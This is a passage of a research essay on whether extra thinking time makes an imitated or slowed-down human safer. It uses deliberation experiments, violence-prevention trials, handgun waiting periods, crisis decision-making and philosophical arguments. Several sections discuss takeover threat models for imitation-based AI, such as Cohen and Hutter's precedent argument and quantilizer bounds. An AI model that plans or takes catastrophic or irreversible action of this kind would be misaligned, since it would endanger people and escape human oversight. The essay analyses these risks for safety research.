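| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

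The parties moved closer together, but this did not always make both more moderate. On all six proposals, both parties moved in the same direction. Democrats became more opposed to admitting fewer refugees, which took them further from the middle, but Republicans moved so much further in the same direction that the gap shrank. On 21 of the 26 proposals, only one party moved towards the middle. Over the weekend, people seem to have moved towards whichever side had the stronger argument, and that side was sometimes already quite far from the middle.

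Still, several of the more sweeping proposals lost support in both parties, including the newborn bonds, the higher minimum wage, forced departure for undocumented immigrants, and a requirement for zero-emission vehicles. Democrats had worried about the cost of some economic proposals and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different economies. People often like a drastic plan less after hearing a good objection to it, which is the intended effect of a check.

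People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, because they had no room to move outwards and people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the second time. But the change was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal. Participants also came to like their opponents more, with Democrats' average rating of Republicans rising from 19 to 33 out of 100 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rising from 20 to 35.

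It is hard to know which part of the weekend mattered, because the Dallas groups differed from the Colorado ones in their mix of opinions, their moderators, their experts and much else. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, people given only the written information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that a good library may not be enough for someone thinking alone. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), another study of deliberation, links changes of opinion to the well-reasoned arguments that people take up, which standard measures of polarization may miss.

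### How long the change lasted

Most of the shift in participants' views disappeared after they went home. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined answers on the polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, but by the following July it had risen back to 4.0. On the economy, it rose from 4.3 to 4.8 and then returned to 4.3. Compared with the control group, the overall effect on policy views seems to have vanished in the long term, although participants voted differently from the control group a year later.

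The researchers expected people to drift back towards their old opinions once they returned to their usual friends and news. Ordinary life has this effect whether a weekend has made people wiser or more fanatical. A slowed-down human may have no ordinary life to return to between thoughts, in which case nothing outside would pull them back from whatever direction they started moving in. Over very long periods, that could become value drift.

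### Who makes the case against

These findings are fairly reassuring for plans that people already recognise as terrible. Nearly everyone starts out firmly against mass killing, so thinking alone or talking with like-minded people would probably strengthen most people's opposition. The exceptions are the few who start out tempted, and like-minded company would make them worse.

A plan that looks wonderful at first is more worrying. Its inventor already favours it, and may spend the extra time filling in details that make it look even better. In Sadler and Tesser's experiment, people who thought about their partner listed more thoughts that matched their first impression than distracted people did, but no more that went against it. The thinking time in these experiments was very short, ninety seconds or ten minutes, and someone with years might eventually become their own best critic, but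 the results give little reason to count on that.

Mixed groups and balanced arguments seem to help, but somebody has to provide them. Fishkin's team could write a fair briefing on the minimum wage because politicians and economists had argued about it for decades. Nobody has written the case against a plan that one person has just invented. If that person has been thinking for a thousand years, an ordinary critic might not understand the plan well enough to find its flaws.

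## Field trials and laws that make people slow down

Some researchers have studied pauses outside the laboratory by counting arrests, deaths and uses of force. The best evidence comes from two training programmes in Chicago, one for teenage boys and one for police officers, and from American laws that make people wait a few days for a handgun.

### Teaching boys to question their first reaction

Youth Guidance, a Chicago nonprofit, runs Becoming a Man, a school programme for teenage boys. Once a week, about eight boys miss a class to spend an hour with a counsellor. In the first exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball from his partner, and almost everyone tries to force it out of the partner's fist. The counsellor then points out that nobody asked for it. The partners usually say they would have handed it over, since it's only a ball.

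The programme draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. It doesn't tell boys never to fight, because in their neighbourhoods a boy who never fights back can become an easy victim. Counsellors say some boys are not aggressive enough, and the programme may lead them to stand up for themselves more often.

*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomized trials. The first covered 2,740 boys in 18 schools in 2009–10, and the second 2,064 boys in nine high schools over two years from 2013. The researchers chose at random which boys to invite, then compared their arrest records with those of the boys who weren't invited. Only about half of the invited boys attended, so the researchers estimated the effect on those who did by assuming that the invitation had no effect on those who didn't.

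By the end of the programme, participation had reduced arrests for violent crime by 45% in the first trial and 50% in the second, and total arrests by 28% and 35%. With the two trials combined, the main results were still at or near statistical significance after a correction for testing several outcomes. Arrests for disorderly conduct and for disobeying an officer did not change. These should have fallen most if the boys were committing as many crimes as before and had only learned to get on better with the police.

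In the first trial, the reduction in arrests did not last after the programme ended, though more of the participants went on to finish high school. The researchers had no later data for the second trial.

Two more trials by the same team had less encouraging results. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) covers all four trials, which included 9,804 boys in total.

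| Trial | Boys | Schools | Effect on arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 2,740 | 18 | Violent-crime arrests down 45% |
| 2013–15 | 2,064 | 9 | Down, but the size and significance depend on the method |
| 2013–15, alongside a trial of maths tutoring | 2,633 | 12 | No benefit, and possibly more arrests |
| 2014–15, first year of a two-year course | 2,367 | 21 | Mostly down, but generally not significant |

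Across all four trials, the estimated fall in violent-crime arrests ranges from 19% to 37%, depending on when the researchers measure it, and only the 37% estimate is statistically significant. The Crime Lab could not determine from its data why the third trial went badly, though the schools in it may have been better organised and tended to be in areas with less crime. The programme probably does reduce violence, but by less than the first two trials suggested.

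### A few days' wait for a handgun

A waiting period is a compulsory delay, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in these laws in the United States between 1970 and 2014. States did not adopt these laws at random, so the researchers compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere over the same years. This removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of nationwide trends. The researchers also adjusted for other factors, including income, poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population.

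A second comparison used the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in 1994. It imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one, so local trends in violence are less likely to have prompted the change. The table shows the main estimates converted to percentages.

| Deaths | All changes in the law, 1977–2014 | The same, allowing each state its own trend | Brady Act, 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
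| Gun homicides | −17% | −12% | −17% |
| Other homicides | −3% | −3% | −7% |
| Gun suicides | −7% | −1% | −6% |
| Other suicides | −1% | +5% | +2% |

The fall in gun homicides is statistically significant in every column, and none of the changes in other homicides is. People who had to wait for a gun therefore don't seem to have killed by other means instead. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate is still wide, from a fall of about 5% to one of about 28%. The suicide result is weaker because it nearly disappears when each state has its own trend, and a rise in other suicides may offset what remains.

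The effect of waiting periods seems to last, unlike that of the boys' programme. Gun homicides were 16% to 18% lower in each of the first three years after a waiting period began, and 17% lower from the fourth year on. This makes sense because the law applies to each new purchase and doesn't depend on anyone remembering a lesson.

The homicide result is open to doubt. Gun homicides were already about 7% lower than expected in the year before a wait began, though that could be chance. Homicides without guns were about 10% lower in the year after. That drop was borderline significant, and it is hard to attribute to a delay in buying guns, so something else may have been reducing violence at the same time. The estimates are also smaller when small states count as much as large ones.

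The Brady Act introduced background checks along with the wait, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the wait. Luca and colleagues separated the two effects statistically, using states that got one without the other. Without that adjustment, the fall in gun homicides is only about 10% and could easily be due to chance.

Other researchers trust the suicide result more than the homicide result. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* says that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that the evidence on homicides is limited. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, which examines Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait, cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. So a wait probably prevents some gun deaths, but the 17% figure for homicides is less certain than its appearance in two comparisons suggests.

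### Police officers who looked for another explanation

Police officers often have to judge a stranger's intentions in seconds. In a dark alley, an officer may mistake the phone in a shouting man's hand for a gun. In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) tested a 16-hour course that teaches officers to come up with more than one explanation for what they see. Officers learn to spot habits such as assuming the worst or taking a stranger's behaviour personally. They practise in a simulator and then discuss what they might have misread. One exercise asks them to describe a scene as a camera would record it, leaving out interpretations such as disrespect.

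The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 of the trial's 2,070 Chicago officers to the course. The others took different police training for the same number of required hours, so the comparison tests the effect of what the course taught, not of time away from the street.

Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less often. Untrained officers used it 38 times a month per 1,000 officers, and the course prevented about nine of those. Arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, which officers sometimes make out of irritation, also fell by 23%. Trained officers' overall activity did not change, so they weren't avoiding work. They also took about half as many days off for injuries.

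The effects seem to have faded during the year, though the estimates are too imprecise to show when. Over the full 12 months, use of force was down 12% and discretionary arrests were down 18%. Dube and colleagues expect that officers would need refresher courses. Results for America, which catalogues evidence on public programmes, notes that these findings come from a single study in one city.

Nobody can tell whether the course reduced killings, because the officers in the trial were involved in only 20 incidents of lethal force in the following year, too few for a useful comparison. Catastrophic actions would be far rarer, so an effect on them would be even harder to measure.

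### Time, temper or method

A waiting period gives gun buyers time but no advice about how to use it, and they still receive the gun at the end. Luca and colleagues suggest that the delay could save lives because a buyer's anger may pass, the chance to use the gun may pass, or someone with a short-lived motive may not bother to buy one. Their data can't distinguish among these explanations.

The difference matters for an imitated human who thinks while the clock is stopped between actions. That person could still calm down, but the opportunity to act would be unchanged when the clock restarted. If waiting periods work mainly because the opportunity passes, for example because the intended victim has left town, they provide little evidence about the effect of thinking time.

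Some of the benefit may not require a change of mind. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, about 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 53% of those by hanging. If a wait led 100 people to attempt hanging instead of using a gun, about 37 more of them would survive.

The boys' programme added very little time. After the first year of the second trial, researchers gave 490 of the boys $10 each and told them that an unseen partner, who did not exist, had taken $6 of it. Each boy then said how much he wanted to take from the partner in return. When the boys could answer at once, those outside the programme took about 1.1 seconds, and participation raised this to about two. When the researchers made everyone spend 30 seconds on another task first, the gap between the groups shrank by more than half.

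The slower boys did not take less money, however. The Crime Lab sees this as consistent with its theory, which predicts that boys will stop to judge the situation but does not predict what they will then decide. That may be right, but this result gives little support to a theory that would fit either outcome. A survey also found no clear change in how automatically the boys said they reacted.

The programme includes a trusted adult, relaxation exercises and college visits, and any of these might have helped. Summer jobs seem to reduce violence too. In *Rethinking the Benefits of Youth Employment Programs*, Davis and Heller found that violent crime fell even among young people whose employment did not improve. They doubt that the jobs worked just by keeping people busy. A job doesn't teach anyone to question their first reaction, so a fall in violence isn't by itself a sign that people have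 learned to pause.

The police trial gives better evidence for a taught method. Four months after the course, 1,696 officers took several tests. In one, they watched a driver jump out of his car during a traffic stop and listed possible reasons. Trained officers gave no more reasons than the others, but their reasons were more varied, and they were more likely to suggest that the driver needed help. In another test, officers looked at ambiguous photographs, and trained officers remembered more details that counted against their own interpretation.

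Because of Heller's work, the researchers had expected trained officers to take longer. Instead, the trained officers spent no more time looking at the photographs and reached a conclusion faster. The course had told them to make better use of the time they had, but never to slow down. In the simulator, they were more likely than other officers to shoot people who posed a deadly threat, and no more likely to shoot people who didn't. They seem to have become better at telling the two apart, which a general reluctance to act would not explain.

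The course also taught breathing exercises and ways to manage stress, so part of the result may be due to officers being calmer. But extra time can't explain much of it. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people punished differently after thinking about profit for 30 seconds than after thinking about fairness for 30 seconds.

Someone designing an imitated human could easily impose a delay every time, but lengthening it may soon stop helping. *Trends and Disparities* reports that waits of two to seven days were the most effective at reducing gun deaths, although some states require up to 14. A method can work in seconds, but people seem to lose it within months unless somebody reminds them, so a person thinking alone for a thousand years would have to remind themselves.

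### Harm on impulse and harm for a reason

The three studies mostly concern impulsive harm, which people do in anger, fear or haste and would reject if they stopped to think. A person who does reasoned harm has already thought about it and still believes it is worthwhile. In the model of searching and checking, a pause can stop impulsive harm but not reasoned harm, which passes every check.

A staff member at Chicago's juvenile detention centre made much the same distinction when speaking to Heller and colleagues. By his estimate, 20% of the residents would hurt people if they were free. He told the other 80% that they wouldn't be there if he could give them back ten minutes of their lives. His figures are only an impression, but a trial at the centre suggests that many residents could change. It followed 2,693 admissions of young men, whom the centre assigned at random to ordinary or reformed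 units. The reformed units had better-educated staff, rewards for good behaviour and daily sessions similar to Becoming a Man. Their residents were 21% less likely to return, though it's unclear which of the reforms was responsible.

Arrest records from the boys' programme also fit the distinction. Violent-crime arrests fell across the four trials, but arrests for property and drug crimes hardly changed. In the study of summer jobs, young people whose employment improved committed more property crime than similar people without the programme. Theft and drug dealing usually involve more calculation than fighting, but plenty of theft is impulsive, so this is only a rough test.

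The most violent people may also be harder to change. Lardén, Högström and Långström (2021), in *Effectiveness of an Individual Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention for Serious, Young Male Violent Offenders*, describe the results of earlier psychological treatment for young violent offenders in residential care as unsatisfactory. This is a reason not to assume that what works for an average schoolboy works for the person a designer should worry about most, though it doesn't show that the offenders' violence was reasoned.

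These studies therefore support only the conclusion that pauses, and training in how to use them, can reduce the harm people do under stress. But a slowed-down human is supposed to be calm already, with no provocation to recover from and no deadline. Most of the benefit in these studies would come from the first few hours or days of extra time, and they give no reason to expect another century to add to it.

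Catastrophes are also less likely than street violence to be impulsive. Someone can fire a gun in a rage, but causing vast and irreversible harm would usually take preparation, and people who plan attacks for months have already had time to cool off. Suppose that 80% of all harmful acts are impulsive but only 1% of catastrophic ones are. A pause that prevented every impulsive act would look very successful in a field trial because it would cut harmful acts by 80%, but it would cut catastrophes by only 1%.

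Police officers learned to ask themselves, "What else could I be missing?", and that habit might be more useful to a calm person than the pause itself. It would help most when a plan rests on a factual mistake, such as wrongly believing that a rival is preparing to attack. But a planner in a sealed room may never find out what the rival intends, whereas an officer can often find out within seconds whether a man is holding a phone.

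## What the historical record of human harm shows

People have always harmed one another, but nobody has yet taken over or wiped out all of humanity. That is some reason to trust a machine that imitates people. How far that trust should extend to an imitated human with more time to think depends on why nobody has done it.

### The argument from precedent

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be such a poor imitation of a human that it would be easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator would imitate humans well, so it would very likely not do this.

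This argument is strong for machines that copy existing people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers machines that predict people instead, and points out that a prediction can go beyond anything the machine has seen a human produce. The machine only has to predict that a more capable human would exist under some condition. Asking for someone who has thought for a thousand years sets such a condition. The machine is still limited to what a conceivable human could do, but that limit is much looser than what people have actually done.

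The first premise is partly about ability, and extra time weakens it. Cohen and Hutter say that people can't come up with plans that would take over the real world. So they aren't worried about a machine that imitates someone writing a story about a superintelligence, since the writer can describe a takeover but wouldn't know how to carry one out. They also describe ordinary human planning as pretty good but a bit lazy, unlike the exhaustive planning they consider dangerous. A person with a thousand years to plan has much less need to plan lazily.

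More time to plan doesn't guarantee power. The Catholic Church has had many centuries to make plans and has never come close to controlling the world, but its rivals had the same centuries to respond. An imitated human given extra time thinks while no time passes for anyone else, so nobody else gets a chance to respond.

The second premise, about willingness, holds up better because extra time doesn't obviously make anyone content to see humanity die out. We can't confirm it directly from history because nobody has had total control. Perhaps the nearest case is the four years after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not try to conquer the world with them, but it had few bombs and probably couldn't have succeeded. Rulers with almost unchecked power over a single country are less reassuring examples, because several killed millions of people.

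The argument also covers only one route to disaster. A leader who starts a nuclear war expecting to win it has taken a catastrophic action without gaining total control or wanting extinction.

### Unable or unwilling

The historical record doesn't separate people who were unable to cause a catastrophe from people who were unwilling to. More time and ability could remove the inability, but the unwillingness may last as long as a person's values do. Risk estimates based on the record therefore depend heavily on which of the two prevented catastrophes.

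If an event has not happened in N independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/N. Roughly 100 billion people have lived and none has taken over the world, so counting each life as a trial puts the rate of takeover below about one in 33 billion. But almost none of those people had any means of doing it. If only 10,000 had a real opportunity, the limit for people with an opportunity is about one in 3,300, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that a hundredfold, to about one in 33. The record sets no limit for people who have thought for a thousand years, because no one has done so.

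### Attackers who take their time

Planned attacks provide some evidence about people who had time to reconsider and went ahead. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 shootings in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013, using police files available to the FBI. Of the attackers, 77% spent a week or longer planning, and 46% spent at least that long acquiring what they needed. Two thirds planned for at least a month, according to Security Magazine.

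These percentages leave out many cases. The researchers could estimate planning time for only 34 of the 63 attackers, and 26 of those had planned for at least a week. The share of all 63 who planned that long could be anywhere from 41% to 87%. The 63 shootings were also selected from a list of 160. Silver and colleagues dropped those with too little background information and any that looked spontaneous, such as a fight that got out of hand. Because the study excluded the clearest unplanned cases, it can't show how much of this violence is planned.

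At least 26 of the 63 attackers studied by Silver and colleagues stuck to a plan to kill for a week or more. Their violence was reasoned rather than impulsive, even if the reasoning was terrible. Of the 63, 79% seem to have acted on a grievance, most often over a relationship or a job. The study describes a grievance as a sense of injustice that can come to fill a person's thoughts. Some attackers also experienced a triggering event, such as a romantic rejection, which seemed to hasten the attack but not to have first set them on that course.

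Every attacker either lived with someone or had significant contact with other people, and 56% revealed something of their intentions to a third party. In 83% of cases, someone who noticed worrying behaviour spoke to the attacker about it. Since the study includes only people who went on to attack, it can't show how often such a conversation prevents an attack.

Larger attacks can take far longer to prepare. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed proposed an early version of the September 11 attacks to Osama bin Laden in 1996, five years before they happened. The plotters had time to reconsider, but they used it to recruit and train.

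### Planners who never attack

The 77% figure estimates the share of attackers who had planned, so it doesn't show how dangerous planning is. That depends on what share of planners go on to attack.

The 160 shootings took place over 14 years, or about 11 a year. If 77% of them followed a week or more of planning, there were about nine planned attacks a year in a country that then had roughly 230 million adults. Nobody knows how many adults spend a week planning such an attack, so the table shows results for three guesses.

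| Adults who plan an attack each year | Number of planners | Planned attacks | Chance that a planner attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 230 | 9 | 1 in 26 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,300 | 9 | 1 in 260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 9 | 1 in 2,600 |

All three rows fit the FBI's figure equally well. Even if we knew which row was right, we wouldn't know whether time to plan makes an attack more likely. Suppose 10,000 people feel a sudden wish to attack someone, and 50 would do it if they had to act at once. After a month to think, only ten go ahead. Every attacker has planned for a month, yet the month has prevented 80% of the attacks. If the month had instead led 100 people to attack, every attacker would still have planned for a month.

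Silver and colleagues cite a 2015 national survey in which 1.1% of American adults had made serious plans for suicide in the past year and 0.6% had attempted it. Even if everyone who made an attempt had planned it, nearly half of the people with serious plans did not attempt suicide that year. Some of them may have made an attempt later, and suicide is very different from murder, but planning a grave and irreversible act doesn't commit a person to doing it.

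### Years apart from other people

A few attackers had much more than a month to think. Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician, resigned from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1969 and two years later moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He explained his reasons in an essay of about 35,000 words, arguing that people should bring down industrial society because it was destroying human freedom.

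Kaczynski was brilliant and had years alone with few distractions, which sounds uncomfortably like someone a designer might want to imitate. He kept approving his own plan for 17 years. Other people stopped him, after his brother recognised the ideas in his published essay and went to the FBI.

Solitude may not have made him violent, however. By his own account, he had thought about killing people while still a student, and a court psychiatrist diagnosed schizophrenia, which he disputed. His years alone did give him time to develop a theory and the means to act on it.

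Something similar happened within a group, the Japanese religious organization Aum Shinrikyo. It began in 1984 as a small yoga class. Many members later gave up their jobs and families to live in its compounds, where almost everyone they met shared the leader's beliefs. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. In 1995 they released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

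Several of the people involved in the subway attack were scientists or doctors, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain it. Outside pressure partly explains it, because the leaders expected a police raid and seem to have hoped the attack would disrupt the raid. A slowed-down human with no enemies might never face that kind of pressure.

These two cases show that years of thought, alone or in a closed group, can end in mass violence, but they are very little evidence of how often this happens. Monks and hermits of several religions have spent decades in similar conditions, and hardly any of them have killed anyone.

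### From air strike to blockade

Government crises offer better evidence that time makes people more cautious. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba. He met his advisers that morning and agreed that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade, according to *Inside JFK's Decisionmaking During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Sherwin, 2020). Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

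A participant interviewed by the Boston broadcaster WGBH remembered much the same change. The first reaction was that they would probably have to "take them out", and the difficulties became clear only after a day or so of discussion. But the early support for a strike was not unanimous. *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, from JFK: The Last Speech, cites a count by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, in which 11 people favoured a blockade after the first meeting and nine, including both Kennedys, wanted a strike.

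The president gave much of the credit to the time they had to deliberate. In a television interview that December, published in The American Presidency Project's *After Two Years* (1962), he said about 15 people had worked on the decision for five or six days and had often changed their minds. He doubted they would have chosen as prudently in the first 24 hours. When he showed the evidence to members of Congress just before the announcement, several suggested a different course, and he thought they would have come to agree with his after five days of weighing the options. He was defending his own decision, but this is at least a rough comparison between people who had the time and people who didn't.

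Extra thought did not move everyone towards restraint. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* covers the discussion on 19 October, after the group had begun leaning towards a blockade. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that after a sleepless night of reflection he now favoured an air strike, because a blockade would not remove the missiles. Four others at the meeting also wanted a strike. Robert Kennedy objected that a surprise attack would recall Pearl Harbor and kill thousands of Cubans.

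The advisers then split into two groups to write a plan for each option, and spent the late afternoon criticising both plans. By evening, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and others were saying that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted a first move that would give both governments time to step back. Through discussion, the advisers had found an option that left the others open, though nobody had proved that a strike would be a disaster.

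The model of searching and checking leaves out a preference for reversible plans, which gives some protection even from flaws that nobody can see. In Cuba, Sherwin says, an invading army would have met four times as many Soviet troops as the CIA had estimated, armed with tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence had not discovered. He believes that an invasion would have started a nuclear war. The advisers avoided those weapons even though thinking for longer could not have revealed them.

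Delay was also risky. According to a Council on Foreign Relations account, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that more missiles would become operational every day. A slowed-down human would not face this risk.

But some of the people who had thought longest about Cuba were the least cautious. The Joint Chiefs had decided by March 1960 that Fidel Castro's government must go, and in October 1962 they still unanimously recommended a surprise attack. The failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961 also followed about a year of planning. Kennedy admitted that his advisers in the executive branch had unanimously backed it and had been wrong, according to the American Presidency Project.

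### Deadlines and stress

Researchers have looked for a more general link between time pressure and bad decisions in crises. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) analysed messages between leaders in the weeks before the First World War to test whether stress makes them more preoccupied with time and less concerned about the distant future.

George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, quotes Holsti's later summary of the evidence. As stress rose, leaders became more concerned with time pressure and often ignored information that didn't fit their expectations. They felt they had fewer and fewer options, but believed their enemies were still free to choose. Two governments that think this way can easily end up at war, because each leaves it to the other to stop.

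If that is right, removing deadlines would remove one cause of catastrophe, but it might create another problem. George writes that officials who see no immediate need to decide may put a difficult issue out of their minds and miss the chance to learn more about it. He also notes that moderate stress often improves decisions, and that only severe stress makes them worse.

In 1914, more than five weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Britain's entry into the war, much longer than Kennedy's advisers had. Austria-Hungary's leaders took nearly four of those weeks to prepare an ultimatum that they expected Serbia to reject, then gave Serbia 48 hours to answer.

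How people use the time may matter more than how much they have. In 1987 Herek, Janis and Huth studied whether governments that made decisions more carefully got better results in international crises. *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) found serious problems in their study, mainly because its sources on the Cuban crisis were incomplete. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow examined the same question using 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 experts rate the outcomes.

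The researchers found that the situation a group faced made very little difference to the outcome. The group's structure and the way it handled information were both related to how well the decision served the country and how much conflict followed. This agrees with the Chicago police trial, in which officers improved without taking longer. But the evidence is weaker than a trial's, because the researchers worked from case histories, whose authors usually knew how each decision had ended.

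### Practising for nuclear war

Governments can also rehearse decisions they hope never to make. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of American war games in which senior officials acted out possible nuclear crises. The players tended to decide against launching nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), reviewing Pauly's work in *Article Review 120*, says that it covers 26 games played between 1958 and 1972, and that the officials were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s.

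Their reasons for restraint bear on whether people are unable or unwilling to do harm. The officials who played mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about the usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, damage to their reputation in eight, and ethics in only three. If fear of retaliation restrains people, a slowed-down human who found a way to avoid retaliation would lose that restraint. The officials may have had moral objections that they saw no need to mention, but it would be unsafe to assume so.

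Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, and some descriptions of the scenarios are too brief to show whether using nuclear weapons would have been tempting. A game about a crisis in Poland, for instance, might never have called for American military action.

The design of a game can also change what people do. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games played in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that studied nuclear strategy. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The article attributes the difference mainly to how realistic the games were. Someone who spent centuries in a sealed room thinking about the world might start to treat the world the way the mathematicians treated their game, because the people in it would become very abstract.

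### Officials who had time and planned atrocities

Some governments have spent months carefully planning enormous harm. In the first half of 1941, German officials prepared to seize food from the parts of the Soviet Union that Germany was about to invade. They wrote that they expected tens of millions of people to starve as a result. German forces could not carry out the plan in full, but they starved huge numbers of people, including many of the roughly three million Soviet prisoners of war who died in captivity.

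In January 1942, 15 senior officials met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, which was already under way. About half had doctorates. They knew what the plan would do to its victims, so checking it more thoroughly would only have made it more efficient.

Long reviews can also fail to stop harm in less murderous institutions. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Alabama, and did not give them penicillin after it became the standard treatment. A panel of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. The study ended three years later, after a newspaper story caused a public outcry.

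These cases show that a plan isn't necessarily even reasonably safe just because many educated people have spent a long time on it. They don't show that planning made anyone's values worse. The Nazi leadership already had murderous aims, and planning gave its officials a way to act on them. Someone who began with decent values might use the same time to find reasons to refuse.

### What the records leave out

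Historians can study only the crises that left people alive to study them. George observed that every confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union had ended without war between them. Kennedy saw the problem with learning from such a record when he remarked, after hearing the Joint Chiefs' advice on Cuba, that if he followed it, nobody would be alive to tell them they were wrong.

Suppose the world goes through ten crises, each with a 10% chance of a war that nobody survives. The chance of getting through all ten is about 35%. If the risk is only 1% each time, the chance is about 90%. In both cases, any historians who exist afterwards will find ten crises that ended peacefully. Philosophers disagree about how much the survivors may conclude from this, but the survivors shouldn't treat it like an ordinary run of ten successes. A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left some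 historians alive, so the problem is less severe for the Cuban missile crisis.

People also preserve some records more carefully than others. Kennedy's advisers spent decades describing how they had avoided a war, while only one of the 30 copies of the Wannsee minutes survives.

War games avoid part of this problem, because the organisers can keep a record however the game ends. But the players know nobody will really die, which may make them bolder or more willing to lose.

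Studies of attackers include only people who still attacked after having time to think, so they have the opposite bias to histories of nuclear crises. Silver and colleagues suggest comparing attackers with people who planned an attack but were stopped. That would help, but it would still miss anyone who planned an attack, thought it over and quietly gave it up.

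## Arguments about what very long reflection does to a person

Nobody has thought for longer than a human lifetime, so any claim about what a thousand years of reflection would do to a person has to rely on argument. AI researchers and philosophers disagree even about whether reasoning or instinct is the more dangerous part of a person.

### Reason and instinct

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, thinks AI researchers are too quick to assume that humans are safe. He made part of his case in two short posts from December 2018, both listed in the LessWrong forum's *Human-AI Safety* index. In one of them, he counts moral and philosophical reflection among humans' built-in safety mechanisms.

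A reader took the opposite view, calling reflection "divergent and unsafe" and low-level instincts the real safety checks. The reader imagined someone whose grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but who feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. The argument seems to need three premises.

1. Someone who reasons for long enough can reach almost any conclusion.
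2. Revulsion at killing doesn't come from reasoning, so a bad argument leaves it in place.
3. Mass killing usually requires somebody to overrule that revulsion.

If all three hold, a person with more time is more dangerous, because they have more chances to find an argument that persuades them to ignore their gut feeling. A long argument also deserves less trust than its individual steps. If each of 50 steps has an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 36%. A strong feeling that the conclusion is monstrous is therefore good evidence that a step is unsound.

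The third premise fits the officials who planned mass starvation in 1941 better than it fits ordinary violence. In the Chicago trials, training prevented harm that came largely from instincts such as anger and fear. Many people have also felt an instinctive disgust toward foreigners.

Dai replied that evolution and experience trained our instincts on a narrow range of situations, so we can't trust them outside that range. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps even if the player never means to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Few people have a gut feeling about this that they would trust. Leaving the game on isn't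 necessarily safe either, because it might use up resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

A slowed-down human would often be in the player's position. People instinctively object to shooting a crowd, but they may not have the same reaction to a plan that slowly changes the chemistry of the sea and starves as many people a century later.

Dai later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other. This seems better than trusting either alone, although he pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted. A person can also be so confident in one that they ignore the other. Someone who has lived with a plan for 300 years may no longer feel revulsion at it, which leaves only reasoning to catch any mistake in it.

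### The hope that time corrects mistakes

The best-known case for trusting long reflection is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would have to extrapolate these wishes from the people who exist now.

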